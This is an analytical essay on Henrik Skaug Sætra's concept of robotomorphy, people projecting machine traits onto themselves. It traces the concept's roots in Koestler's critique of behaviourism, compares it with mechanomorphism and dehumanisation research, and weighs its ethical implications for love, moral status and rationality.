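# Robotomorphy: Henrik Skaug Sætra on humans seeing themselves as machines

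## What robotomorphy means and where the word comes from

Robotomorphy means projecting the characteristics and capabilities of robots, or of machines more broadly, onto human beings. People do this when they describe memory as a hard drive or a bad habit as faulty programming. Scholars who use the word mostly want to know whether this habit of thought changes how people see themselves. Robotomorphy is roughly the reverse of anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human traits to machines, animals and other non-human things.

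Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political scientist, writes about how technology affects politics, ethics and human relationships. He suggested the word "robotomorphy" in a 2019 article and devoted a paper to it in 2021, when he worked at Østfold University College.

### Koestler and the rats

Sætra modelled the word on "ratomorphy", which he found in Arthur Koestler (1905–1983), the Hungarian-British novelist best known for *Darkness at Noon*. Koestler broke with communism in the late 1930s and later turned to writing about science. In *Anti-reductionism at the Confluence of Philosophy and Science*, Stark (2016) links this turn to the break, which left Koestler with a deep mistrust of determinism and looking for a science that had room for human purpose. His main targets were neo-Darwinism, reductionism and behaviourism.

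Behaviourism is an approach to psychology that studies observable behaviour and sets inner experience aside. Wynne, in *What are Animals?*, associates its rise with John B. Watson's work of 1913. Part of its appeal was practical, since researchers can time a rat in a maze but cannot inspect another person's consciousness. Watson went further and objected that consciousness was "neither a definable nor a usable concept".

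Koestler thought psychologists had turned a rule about what to measure into a view of what people are. They "did away with the concept of mind", he wrote in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), and put a chain of conditioned reflexes in its place. He granted that such chains explain a good deal, though perhaps not "scientific discovery and artistic originality". He used the word "ratomorphy" for the mistake of denying humans any faculty that rats lack.

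The title of Koestler's book is a phrase the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used to mock Descartes's idea of the mind as a separate thing inside the body. Koestler agreed with Ryle in rejecting an immaterial soul, but he still thought the behaviourist account of people left out too much. So a person can object to ratomorphy, and by extension to robotomorphy, while holding that human beings are entirely physical.

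Koestler opposed behaviourism, though, and the borrowed word carries some of his caricature of it. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist he attacked most often, did not deny private experience but treated it as more behaviour to be explained. Stark argues that serious scientists took Koestler's scientific writing seriously, but the physicist Dennis Gábor, who had advised him for twenty years, judged the line he took in the 1967 book "a-scientific".

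### Two definitions

Sætra's 2019 article, "The Ghost in the Machine", also takes its title from Koestler. Most of it is about other topics, including computers that beat the best players at chess and Go, people who grow attached to robots, and mental skills that fade when machines take over the work. Sætra introduces "robotomorphy" after explaining ratomorphy, and suggests it may be the right term for our own time if we end up viewing man as "little more than an advanced computer". He follows this with a joke by the psychologist Cyril Burt, that psychology had "bargained away its soul and then gone out of its mind" and now seemed about to lose consciousness too. Burt was not a neutral observer, since he had written the preface to an earlier book by Koestler.

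The general concept came two years later. In *Robotomorphy*, an opinion paper with no data of its own, Sætra (2021) uses the term for what happens when "we project the characteristics and capabilities of robots onto ourselves" to understand something as baffling as a human being.

The 2019 definition applies only when a person concludes that human beings are little more than computers, while the 2021 definition covers the act of comparison, whatever the person concludes. A physiotherapist who compares a patient's elbow to a robot's joint, and thinks no less of the patient for it, meets only the later definition. Sætra's account of ratomorphy changed in the same way. In 2019 it meant denying that people have anything rats lack, which is an error by definition, but by 2021 it meant applying findings about rats to humans, which medical researchers do every day, sometimes with good results.

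Sætra ends the 2021 paper by insisting that he has not argued that robotomorphy is wrong, or that the machine metaphor is entirely misguided. That is hard to reconcile with other passages in the paper. He writes that using robots as our mirror image "entails an unfortunate reductionism", and that people are "somehow tricked into believing that they are robots", which implies that the belief is false.

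On a charitable reading, Sætra defines robotomorphy neutrally and separately claims that the projection tends to give us a reductive picture of human beings. The neutral definition is better because it makes "robotomorphy is reductive" a claim about human psychology that somebody could test and find false, rather than something true by definition. This holds even though much of the 2021 paper's rhetoric fits the older definition.

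Sætra argues that people look to machines for self-knowledge because it is comforting. Consciousness, free will and the soul are unsettling topics, and machines are relatively comprehensible. In a footnote, he addresses the objection that modern AI systems are notoriously opaque. He concedes that their outputs may be practically impossible to predict, but maintains that we still know how they function and what processes lead to the unpredictable results, which is more than we can say of people. This is debatable, since knowing how engineers trained a neural network is very different from knowing why it gave a particular answer. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because people only need to feel that they understand machines for projection to be comforting.

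### Why robots

Although the word "robotomorphy" refers to robots, the 2019 remark was about computers. In the 2021 paper, Sætra puts robots first because they imitate the body as well as the mind. He compares the computer to a small make-up mirror that shows only the head, and the robot to a full-length mirror. He is mainly interested in real robots. Fictional robots prompt audiences quite openly to think about human nature, whereas he suspects that real ones affect people's view of themselves less explicitly.

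He nevertheless includes computers and other machinery. Robots run on computers, advanced computers came before advanced robots, and people were already describing the mind in computer terms. This is sensible, but the example Sætra offers as perhaps the most basic, the comparison of human memory with a computer's, involves neither a robot nor a body. The full-length mirror therefore explains his choice of name better than it explains his examples.

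### Neighbouring ideas

Anthropomorphism is the easiest to distinguish from robotomorphy, because it projects in the opposite direction. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, define it as a tendency to imbue the behaviour of nonhuman agents with "humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions, or emotions". They propose that whether people do this depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much they want to explain what the agent is doing, and how much they want company.

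Sætra also appeals to the wish to explain, but the condition about knowledge is harder to fit to his account. Most people know far more about being human than about robots, so it is easy to see why they would describe a robot in human terms and harder to see why they would describe themselves in robot terms. For his account to work, the machine has to be the more familiar of the two, so he relies heavily on his point about comprehensibility. He has no matching theory of when people project machine traits onto themselves.

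Mechanomorphism is much closer to robotomorphy. The psychologist R. H. Waters proposed the word in 1948, as "a new term for an old mode of thought", to describe attributing mechanical characteristics to the individual and interpreting human behaviour through concepts that belong to machines. In 1986, Linnda Caporael paired it with anthropomorphism as the "two faces of the human machine", the person seen as a computer and the computer seen as a person. Writers on animals use the word more broadly. Karlsson (2012), in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, uses it for the habit of attributing mechanical properties to anything non-mechanical, which would include a biologist describing a dog as a bundle of reflexes. Karlsson also reports an argument that people cannot help making analogies, and that those who refuse to describe animals in human terms will end up describing them in mechanical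 ones.

As a label for seeing people as machines, Sætra's word adds nothing to Waters's "mechanomorphism". Every case that fits Sætra's 2021 definition also fits Waters's, and the 2021 paper does not discuss the older term. Sætra does add a narrower focus on robots. Unlike a steam engine or a rat, a humanoid robot is designed to resemble people, so anyone who looks to it for self-knowledge sees someone's earlier idea of what people are like. Sætra therefore claims that robotomorphy is recursive, with people's altered self-images shaping the next generation of robots. The narrower focus is less of an advantage once he includes other machines, many of which don't imitate people. Robotomorphy is probably best understood as a special case of mechanomorphism, with a hypothesis about what makes the case special.

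Related terms keep appearing. "Technopomorphism" is in the title of a 2017 post by the education company Pearson, *Technical & human problems with anthropomorphism & technopomorphism*, and in 2026 Valerio Capraro added "LLMorphism" for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. The term easiest to confuse with Sætra's "robotomorphy" is "robotomorphism", which Hoorn and Tuinhof (2019) coined in *A Robot's Sense-making of Fallacies and Rhetorical Tropes* while designing a protocol to help robots cope with users who speak illogically or in metaphors.

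Hoorn and Tuinhof base their account on signal detection theory, which distinguishes false alarms (reporting a signal that is absent) from misses (overlooking one that is present). Here the signal is whatever marks something out as a robot, and the noise is the ordinary variety among humans and robots that makes them resemble each other. The quantity d′ measures how far apart impressions of signal and noise lie, and so how well an observer can tell robot from human. Strong emotion lowers d′. Fear also makes people accept weaker evidence that something is a robot, which Hoorn and Tuinhof illustrate as a move from a 5% to a 10% threshold for error. Frightened people start to detect robots everywhere, and then apply their ideas about machines to other people. In one of the paper's examples, a person chatting with a human stranger wrongly believes that an AI is answering, and so finds the stranger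 rigid and cold. Joy has the opposite effect, so happy users miss the signs of a machine and treat the robot as a friend.

Hoorn and Tuinhof reach these conclusions by reasoning and do not test them. Robotomorphism in their sense is always a false attribution about other people. Sætra's robotomorphy concerns human beings in general, including the person doing the projecting, and need not be false.

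The term mechanistic dehumanisation comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, whose 2006 review distinguished two ways of denying people their humanity. Animalistic dehumanisation denies them refinement, self-control and reason, and so likens them to beasts. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them warmth, emotion, individuality and depth, and so likens them to objects or automata. It always denies people something, whereas projecting robot traits onto them need not, and can even be meant as praise, as when a football commentator calls a tireless midfielder a machine. Dehumanisation can also happen without anyone thinking of machines, as when an official stops noticing that applicants have feelings.

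The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a form of computation carried out by the brain. Sætra presents it as a prime example of people using machines as mirrors, while noting that modern theories of memory do not say the mind is exactly like a computer. As a scientific thesis, it should be judged on evidence, whatever inspired it. Its history also does not fit neatly with the idea that people project their machines onto themselves. Sætra traces the theory to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published their model of neurons as logical units in 1943, before the first general-purpose electronic computer ran. They took their idea of computation from mathematical logic rather than from such a machine.

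### Four test cases

People who say they need to recharge their batteries are attributing a machine's property to themselves. But the 2021 definition of robotomorphy also requires an attempt to make sense of oneself, and most people who use the phrase only mean that they are tired. It becomes robotomorphy, in a small way, when someone starts to reason about their body as if it were a device, for example by concluding that one long sleep will fully restore them however hard the month has been.

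A neuroscientist who defends a computational theory on the evidence is harder to classify. Under the 2019 definition, her view is not robotomorphic unless she adds that people are little more than computers, which the theory does not require. Under the 2021 definition, it depends on how she came by the idea. Suppose she first thought of it while programming, then spent ten years checking its predictions against brain recordings. The idea began as a projection, but she now believes it because of the recordings. Calling her view robotomorphic would describe its origin without showing whether it is true. Her expertise does not rule out a bias, because Sætra holds that metaphors also guide and restrict the experts who use them. She may have tested only the predictions she thought of by comparing the brain to a computer.

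Robotomorphy is defined by how people conceive of human beings, so a manager who treats staff as machines is not necessarily an example of it, though this may look like the clearest of the four cases. A manager who knows that employees get tired and bored but sets the same quotas anyway is callous. If the manager stops seeing them as people with feelings, that is mechanistic dehumanisation. It is robotomorphy only if the manager has come to think that human beings work as robots do, and so sees a slow afternoon as a malfunction. Sætra makes the same distinction when he writes that conceiving of ourselves as robots does not have to mean treating people as robots.

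A child who thinks a robot dog is sad is anthropomorphizing, which is projection in the other direction, from living things onto a machine. Adults do it too. In *Alone Together* (2011), Sherry Turkle described owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo who felt guilty when they failed to entertain it. If a parent explains that the dog only seems sad because of its program, and the child decides that her own sadness must be a program too, she has moved to robotomorphy, because she is applying to herself something she learned about the robot.

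## How machines become models of the human being

Sætra's explanation of robotomorphy begins with metaphor. People explain obscure things by comparing them with things they know better, so they explain minds by comparing them with machines. In his account, they then start to see themselves differently and go on to build machines that fit this new view. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

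### From Hobbes's springs to computer memory

Sætra's earliest example is Thomas Hobbes, who asked in *Leviathan* (1651) "what is the heart, but a spring", and compared the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels. Descartes had held that machinery could not explain certain mental phenomena, but Hobbes thought that even the mind was mechanical. Sætra concludes from the passage that people can use a machine as a mirror, and that they tend to see a reduced version of themselves in it.

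The passage supports the first lesson better than the second. Hobbes starts by asking why we should not say that watches and other self-moving engines have "an artificial life". He thinks we could, because the heart is like a spring. He raises the status of machines at least as much as he lowers that of human beings.

The main modern example is memory. A computer keeps the data it is using in random access memory (RAM), which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off, and keeps everything else on a hard drive or flash drive. A teacher can explain human memory in the same terms. Holding a phone number in mind while dialling it is like using RAM, and knowing one's childhood address is like having a file on the drive. In Sætra's account, George Miller and two colleagues coined the term "working memory" in 1960 for something akin to RAM, and in 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin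 set out a model with separate short-term and long-term stores.

But Sætra also credits William James with anticipating that model in 1890, half a century before the first electronic computers. If so, psychologists did not need a computer to think of dividing memory into parts. At most, the computer gave them a vocabulary for the idea and an easy way to teach it.

Comparing human memory to computer storage is also misleading, because a computer normally retrieves a file exactly as it was stored, whereas people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it and can alter it in the process. A juror who thinks of memory as a hard drive may therefore trust a confident eyewitness too much. Sætra doesn't use this example, but it is the sort of mistake he has in mind.

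### What people lose by the comparison

One of Sætra's two worries is that lay people who learn the metaphor will believe they more or less understand the mind, when they have only learned an analogy. They understand their minds no better than before, but feel a little more like the machines around them. Sætra thinks most children learn a "wildly simplified" version of the computational theory at school and keep believing it because few go on to study neuroscience. This is a guess, since he offers no survey of what schools teach or what adults believe, but researchers could easily check it.

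Sætra also worries that experts neglect whatever the metaphor leaves out. His chief example is emotion, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued people need in order to reason well about their lives. Sætra thinks the picture of the mind as a calculating machine partly obscured this. He also cites the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who charges that the computer metaphor has led researchers to undervalue culture. It is hard to say how much the metaphor limited psychologists' work, because nobody knows what they would have studied if there had been no computers. Any such neglect of emotion has not been permanent, since Sætra reports that the gap between machines and emotional human beings is attracting increasing attention.

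The history of psychology gives Sætra firmer support. In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein argued that scientists often turn their tools into theories about what they study, a habit they called the "tools-to-theories" heuristic. Not long after the mechanical clock was invented, for instance, natural philosophers began to describe motion and gravitation in mechanical terms. The philosopher John Danaher sets out Gigerenzer and Goldstein's argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions.

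A less obvious example is analysis of variance, a statistical procedure for working out which of several factors accounts for a difference in results. By the late 1960s about 70% of experimental articles in psychology journals used it. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes in much the same way. On this theory, we decide why a friend laughed at a comedian by considering whether other people laughed too and whether the friend laughs at every comedian. Psychologists quickly accepted that the mind worked like their own statistical tool.

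The computer also became a model of the human mind. At first the comparison went only one way, with John von Neumann and Alan Turing using human thought as a model for the machines they were designing. In the 1960s and 1970s, cognitive scientists began using the computer as a model for human thought. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) presented an essentially computational model of the mind, and Simon later recalled that using computers had led him to think of a mind as something that ran programs. Other psychologists resisted the theory at first, but came to accept it as more of them used computers to simulate thinking.

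McCulloch and Pitts had no electronic computer to project onto the human being, which is a problem for Sætra. Gigerenzer and Goldstein help because they can explain why so many psychologists later found a computational theory convincing, whoever thought of it first. But they point to familiarity through use, whereas Sætra emphasises comfort. Psychologists used analysis of variance every week, and it was available when they needed a theory, but they probably took no comfort in it. If familiarity is the cause, robotomorphy should be strongest among people who work with robots and weaker among people who have only seen them on television. The history also covers only scientists, and the public may be different.

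### Building a robot to understand a person

Some scientists deliberately compare people with machines. In the synthetic method, a researcher forms a hypothesis about how people do something, builds a machine that works that way, and tests whether the machine can do it too. Rodney Brooks and his colleagues, who built the humanoid robot Cog, said they wanted both to create a flexible, dexterous, general-purpose robot and to understand human cognition. A robot has an advantage over a computer simulation because, like a person, it has a body and must cope with its surroundings.

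Sætra thinks the method has taught us a good deal about human physiology and psychology. However, a successful robot shows only that its mechanism can produce the behaviour, not that people rely on the same mechanism. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies correctly but not in the way a schoolchild does.

Sætra's own warning goes further, and he presents it as the new part of the concept of robotomorphy. Where no objective evidence can show whether a robot-based model is true of people, the model may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose roboticists model human decisions as weighing pros and cons, with feelings treated as noise. People who accept this model may begin to distrust their feelings and list pros and cons instead. A researcher who studies them ten years later will find that the model fits rather well, although it did not fit when the roboticists proposed it.

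A machine model could change people only in traits that depend on what they believe about themselves. Hearing about RAM doesn't help anyone hold more digits in mind, but how people make decisions, or what they expect of a friend, is much more likely to shift with their beliefs. Sætra's warning is therefore serious for models of social and moral life but has little force for memory, the example he relies on most. He does not document a case of such a change. To find one, researchers would need measurements from before a model became popular, or from people who had never come across it.

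### Does the process repeat itself?

Sætra calls robotomorphy recursive, and says this makes it radically different from anthropomorphism. He also speculates that if robots are like us, and our reflections change us, a robot that faces a human being may change too. He doesn't develop this idea, because he regards today's robots as advanced tools without goals or purposes of their own. But a machine may not need goals of its own to change in this way. When a company retrains a chatbot on its users' conversations, contact with people changes the chatbot, even if it has no self-image.

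Sætra's argument requires only that people's ideas about themselves change. Engineers build robots based on their picture of people, the robots alter how people see themselves, and the engineers then build slightly different robots to match. Sætra illustrates this with the history of computing. People first built machines that excelled at logic and narrow reasoning, and began to admire those qualities as ideals. Then they noticed that the machines were little help in explaining feelings, biology or morality. Some roboticists now try to give robots humanlike bodies and something like emotions, which means reducing feelings to something they can program. Even Damasio, once sceptical that machines could have meaningful emotions, has joined this research.

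Sætra's illustration counts partly against him. Engineers moved on from logic machines because people did not fully recognise themselves in them. People kept their self-image and changed the robots to fit it, whereas Sætra worries that they will revise their idea of themselves to fit the robots. His history also gives some support for that worry, in the admiration for pure logic, but it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

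Anthropomorphism can also create a feedback loop, because companies often redesign the robots and chatbots onto which people project human traits. Sætra disagrees, saying that nobody assumes such projection changes the things themselves. That is true of a thunderstorm, which nobody designs, but not of these products. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguish two things that writers often confuse. They use "anthropomorphism" for users perceiving human qualities in a robot, and "anthropomimesis" for developers designing such qualities into it. They expect anthropomimesis usually to increase anthropomorphism, though a clearly non-human machine with too many human touches may strike people as fake.

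*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) reports that the more conscious and humanlike people judged companion chatbots to be, the more positively they saw the technology, whether or not they used it themselves. This is a correlation, but a company that reads it has a reason to make its next chatbot more humanlike, and users will then have more human features to respond to. This loop can continue without any users changing their minds about what a human being is, whereas Sætra's loop depends on a change in how people see themselves.

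### Do people come to see themselves as machines?

The rest of Sætra's argument depends on the claim that people come to use machines as models of the human being. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on this claim, but they were testing related claims, not Sætra's concept. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, suggests that people may either look for whatever still sets them apart from machines or adopt a more mechanistic view of human nature. Some experimental evidence is relevant to each possibility.

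Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found the first in *The AI Effect* (2023). According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of these, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The others seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large gap on the rest. In the main test, around 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

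The people who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher but, to the researchers' surprise, did not rate the shared ones lower. The effect appeared across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, and merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce it.

Santoro and Monin report that after reading about AI, people rated only the distinctively human attributes as more essential. If the reading had made them think of themselves as machines, they should have rated logic and memory as more essential. This is awkward for Sætra, because the ratings come close to measuring his subject, people's conception of a human being. His best reply is that he is mostly interested in long-term shifts. Someone may resist the machine picture after reading one article and still absorb it over twenty years of talking about "processing" their feelings. Santoro and Monin also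 collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

A sense of threat could plausibly explain their result. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who came to believe that robots could have conscious minds saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness. They were also more comfortable with the idea of robots working in shops and restaurants, so the perceived threat did not make them reject robots.

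The evidence for the opposite outcome comes mainly from five preregistered experiments that Kim and McGill report in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024). In each, they varied how socially and emotionally capable a machine seemed, then measured how people regarded or treated other people. The table lists the figure for the more emotional machine first.

| Experiment | Participants | Machines compared | Result |
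|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Humanoid robot dancing, or doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7): 3.04 against 2.64 |
| 2 | 451 | Same videos, robot with ordinary abilities | Dehumanisation of people (1 to 7): 3.32 against 2.99 |
| 2 | (same) | Same videos, robot with X-ray and infrared vision | Dehumanisation of people: 2.83 against 3.16 |
| 3 | 651 | AI therapist, or AI that analyses surveys | Dehumanisation of people: 3.12 against 2.86 |
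| 4 | 280 | Article on AI's emotional skill, or on its emotional limits | Humanness of an average person (0 to 100): 77.8 against 83.4 |
| 5 | 331 | Customer-service AI that adapts to moods, or that writes summaries | Humanness of a human operator (0 to 100): 83.7 against 88.3 |

Kim and McGill also found differences in behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants read about bad working conditions at Amazon and then chose whether they would rather win an Amazon or a Costco gift card. About 65% of those who had read about emotionally skilled AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In the fifth, 37% of those who read about the more emotional assistant gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer-service staff, compared with 50% of those who read about the other one.

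Kim and McGill call the process assimilation. When a machine seems to have feelings, people place it closer to the human category, but they still credit it with much less of a mind than a person. This lowers their idea of what a human is, bringing it closer to the machine. So anthropomorphism can occur alongside something like robotomorphy and help cause it.

The effects are small to moderate, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, and participants still rated the average person far above any AI. Most of the experiments also compare one machine with another. They show that an emotional machine lowers people's view of others more than an unemotional one does, but not whether people exposed to machines think less of humanity than people who have not thought about machines.

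Some of the details fit badly with Sætra's account. He describes the robot mirror as showing people a rational computer, with the emotions hidden. But in Kim and McGill's third experiment, a highly capable medical diagnosis program did not lower people's view of others compared with the basic survey analyser; only the therapist did. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, explains projection in a way that fits this result better. He argues that when a machine talks like a person, people may draw the reverse inference that persons think like the machine, and that the vocabulary of language models then spreads as a way of describing thought. People only have to notice the resemblance for this to happen, even if they don't find the machine comprehensible. Capraro considers the inference mistaken because two systems can produce similar sentences in very different ways. His paper argues that the effect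 exists but does not measure it.

Resemblance may also explain why the effect in the second experiment reversed when the robot could see X-rays. Kim and McGill draw on a theory that people move their judgements towards an example that seems typical and away from one that seems extreme. They cite a study in which people judged themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. A robot with superhuman senses is clearly unlike us, so it makes ordinary people look more human. Santoro and Monin's participants may have reacted similarly, because they read about AI at a time when few people thought it could have a personality or a sense of humour. If so, their result should weaken as machines come to seem more like us. This way of reconciling the two teams' results is tentative, because they asked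 different questions. A person can believe that warmth is essential to being human and also think that a stranger on the phone has little of it.

Actual contact with AI also seems to matter. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 1,261 participants in total. People who had worked on a creative task with an AI rated another person's work lower than people who believed they had worked with a human, even when they thought that person would never see the rating. But harsher ratings are only loosely related to robotomorphy. The participants might have raised their standards after working with a capable partner.

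Kim and McGill, like Tey and colleagues, measured how people see others. Sætra's concept also includes how people see themselves, which Kim and McGill leave to future research. They suggest that employees who work alongside humanlike machines might put up with worse conditions, or might insist more strongly on their own humanity.

Psychologists can measure whether people see themselves as less than human. *Validation of Two Instruments for the Measurement of Dehumanization and Self-Dehumanization*, which concerns healthcare, notes that people who dehumanise themselves tend to do so in mechanistic more than animalistic terms. Robots need not be the cause, even though this seems to support Sætra. *Nonhuman treatment reduces helping others* describes how people whom others treat as tools may come to see themselves that way. A warehouse worker who says she feels like a robot may have got the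 idea from the machines she works beside, or from a supervisor who times her toilet breaks. To tell which, a researcher would have to vary the machines while keeping the supervisor the same.

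## The ethical worries: love, rationality and power

Sætra's main ethical worry is that people who see themselves as robots will begin to judge themselves by what robots can do. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People come to think of themselves as a kind of robot.
2. Robots outdo people at the things robots do, such as calculating quickly or repeating a movement exactly.
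3. So robots become the standard for people, and whatever makes people different from robots looks like a defect.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about what people believe and what robots can do, while the conclusion is about how people ought to be. A woman who accepts that she is a mammal isn't ashamed of running more slowly than a cheetah. To reach the conclusion, we would also have to assume that people ought to be good at whatever robots are good at.

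Sætra himself rejects that assumption. In the conclusion of the 2021 paper, he writes that facts about human nature don't settle how people ought to be, and that people could conceive of themselves as robots without making robots their ideal. He is therefore predicting a mistake by other people. Østfold University College's notice for one of his talks, *How robots and AI tell a story*, has a stronger version of the prediction, in which robots "simultaneously" become ideals to live up to when they become the blueprint for humanity.

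He doesn't explain why people would make this mistake about robots when they don't make it about cheetahs. One plausible reason is that machines have functions. We can call a watch that loses ten minutes a day a bad watch without any theory of ethics, because its function is to keep time. Describing a person as a machine brings in words like "fault" and "malfunction", which already express a judgement.

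On the other hand, people are selective about what they admire in machines. They don't admire a robot vacuum cleaner for getting stuck under the sofa. Industrial robots impress people with their speed, strength and precision, but employers wanted those qualities in workers long before there were robots. Robots may have raised the standard for these qualities without changing which qualities people value.

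### Love that a robot can give

Love is Sætra's most developed example. In *Loving robots changing love* (2021) he treats it as a cultural phenomenon that can change and asks whether robots might change it in either of two ways.

People might redefine love so that robots can take part in it. David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), asked who we are to disagree if a robot says it loves you and acts as if it does. Other researchers draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that social life is a kind of performance, and wonder whether a lover is anything more than someone who does what people expect of a lover. If not, robots can be lovers, and even better ones than people, since they never run out of patience or grow old and offer exactly as much devotion as their owners want. Sætra objects that robots do so well only because researchers have already removed everything robots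 lack from the concept of love.

Love might also change because people get used to the way robots treat them. Sætra uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between deficiency-love, which comes from a person's own unmet needs, and being-love, which is love of the other person for their own sake. Companies build love robots to meet their owners' needs, and the owners have no needs to meet in return. Sætra predicts a drift towards deficiency-love and "a growing expectancy of one-sided worship". A man whose robot asks about his day every evening and never has a bad day itself may come to find a girlfriend's low moods unreasonable.

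This second change could happen without robotomorphy. The man in the example has raised his demands, but he needn't believe that he or his girlfriend resembles a machine. A survey showing that owners of companion robots expect more devotion from human partners would support Sætra's prediction about love, but it wouldn't show whether anyone's idea of a human being had changed.

If love is as malleable as Sætra supposes, a change in it need not be a loss. He allows for this when he asks whether humans will live "down – or it might be up" to robot ideals. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021), in *The Technological Future of Love*, propose judging such changes both by what people currently value in love and by other values, such as autonomy and justice. Many people now think that lovers should be irreplaceable to each other, which is hard to reconcile with a partner that a factory can copy. But some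 people struggle to find a partner and others suffer badly in their relationships, which counts in favour of a technology that could help them. A critic of love robots doesn't have to accept Maslow's distinction. *Online dating and love robots* discusses more familiar features of romantic love that technology may undermine, including commitment, security, and care and concern.

Sætra (2020) had made a similar argument about robots that care for patients, warning that the logic behind them ultimately implies that we would all be best off wired to a computer that kept us perfectly satisfied. This follows only if the patient's satisfaction is all that matters in care, and hospital staff can use a robot to lift patients out of bed without assuming that.

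### What ethical behaviourism claims

Sætra sees the same narrowing of concepts in the work of John Danaher, who defends ethical behaviourism. This is the view that we can decide how we should treat a being from its observable behaviour alone. Sætra takes this to mean that only actions matter ethically, not unobservable thoughts and feelings.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends the narrower claim that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that most people agree has moral status, we should grant the robot the same status. A being has moral status if there are ethical limits on how we may treat it. If we owe dogs protection because they yelp and recoil when hurt, and a robot reacts in the same ways, then either we owe the robot similar protection or we must reconsider our reasons for protecting dogs.

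This is a claim about evidence. Danaher doesn't deny that inner states exist, and he allows that moral status may ultimately depend on sentience. But nobody can observe another being's sentience directly, so he thinks behaviour has to be enough to justify believing in it. He counts brain activity as behaviour, since neuroscientists learn which patterns go with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel.

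In one of Danaher's thought experiments, a person learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based body. If the spouse is as loving and supportive as ever, Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating them as someone who matters. He accepts that behaviour can deceive us, but argues that only more behaviour can expose the deception. For example, if a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, you might discover he was faking when you see him jumping up and down in the street the next day.

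Sætra's reading has some basis in the text, because Danaher writes that what is going on inside "does not matter from an ethical perspective". But he later explains that he means this only as an epistemic point, about what we can know.

Danaher replied to Sætra in a short aside on his blog. He admits that he is probably one of the people encouraging others to rethink human relationships in this way, but he doesn't think this has to impoverish love. He says that relying on behaviour is practically unavoidable when we try to understand our relationships.

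He is right that it is unavoidable. A woman who wonders whether her husband loves her can judge only by his words and actions. But they interest her as evidence of whether he cares about her. If she finds letters in which he admits to staying for her money, she will conclude that he never loved her, however lovingly he behaved. Danaher can accept this because the letters are further behavioural evidence, and Sætra can accept it because it shows that loving behaviour differs from love.

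Sætra and Danaher therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sætra's worry applies to people who start by treating behaviour as evidence of love and end by treating it as all that love is. Koestler accused the behaviourist psychologists of much the same mistake. Danaher doesn't make it in his paper, but he knows that others might. With Nyholm and Earp, he lists "superficial behaviourism" among the worries about robot partners, meaning that such partners might lead people to think of love mainly as outward behaviour and neglect feelings. Nyholm and colleagues respond with what they call cautious optimism, preferring to improve and regulate the technology rather than ban it, though they don't rule out bans.

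Neither Sætra nor Danaher has evidence about how often people make this slip. Santoro and Monin's experiments give some reason to doubt that it is common, because people who had read about AI rated attributes such as love as more essential to being human. However, those participants had only read an article, not lived with a robot that told them it loved them.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) also challenges Danaher's claim about evidence. It argues that the strongest version of his theory relies on inference to the best explanation, and that knowing what kind of thing a robot is often matters to that inference. A toy doll that cries when a child tips it over behaves a little like a baby, but the best explanation is that tipping the doll triggers a switch.

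Danaher discusses a related objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who argues that if a robot's programming explains its actions, we have no good reason to believe they express anything. Danaher replies that being designed doesn't cancel moral status, since a genetically enhanced baby would deserve the same status as any other child. This shows that a designed being can matter morally, but not that a particular designed behaviour is good evidence of feeling. If a company makes its robot say "I love you" because customers who hear it keep paying, the words are weak evidence of love. That is also a fair answer to Levy's question, because we can disagree with the robot when we know why it says what it does.

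Danaher would deny that he lowers the standard of friendship to include robots. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, he argues that robots can plausibly meet the classic, demanding virtue ideal. Whether he preserves that ideal depends on how he reads its requirements. If friends must wish each other well, a robot that only behaves as if it wishes someone well will pass Danaher's test for friendship but not Sætra's.

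### Rationality as the ideal

Sætra worries most about rationality. He thinks people already treat it as the measure of human excellence, and machines seem to surpass them in it. His first example is *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), in which Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths apply ideas from computer science to everyday decisions. They promise that this can teach us about the mind, rationality and "the oldest question of all: how to live". Sætra sees the book as a striking case of people looking to machines for a way to overcome the inefficiency of human thought.

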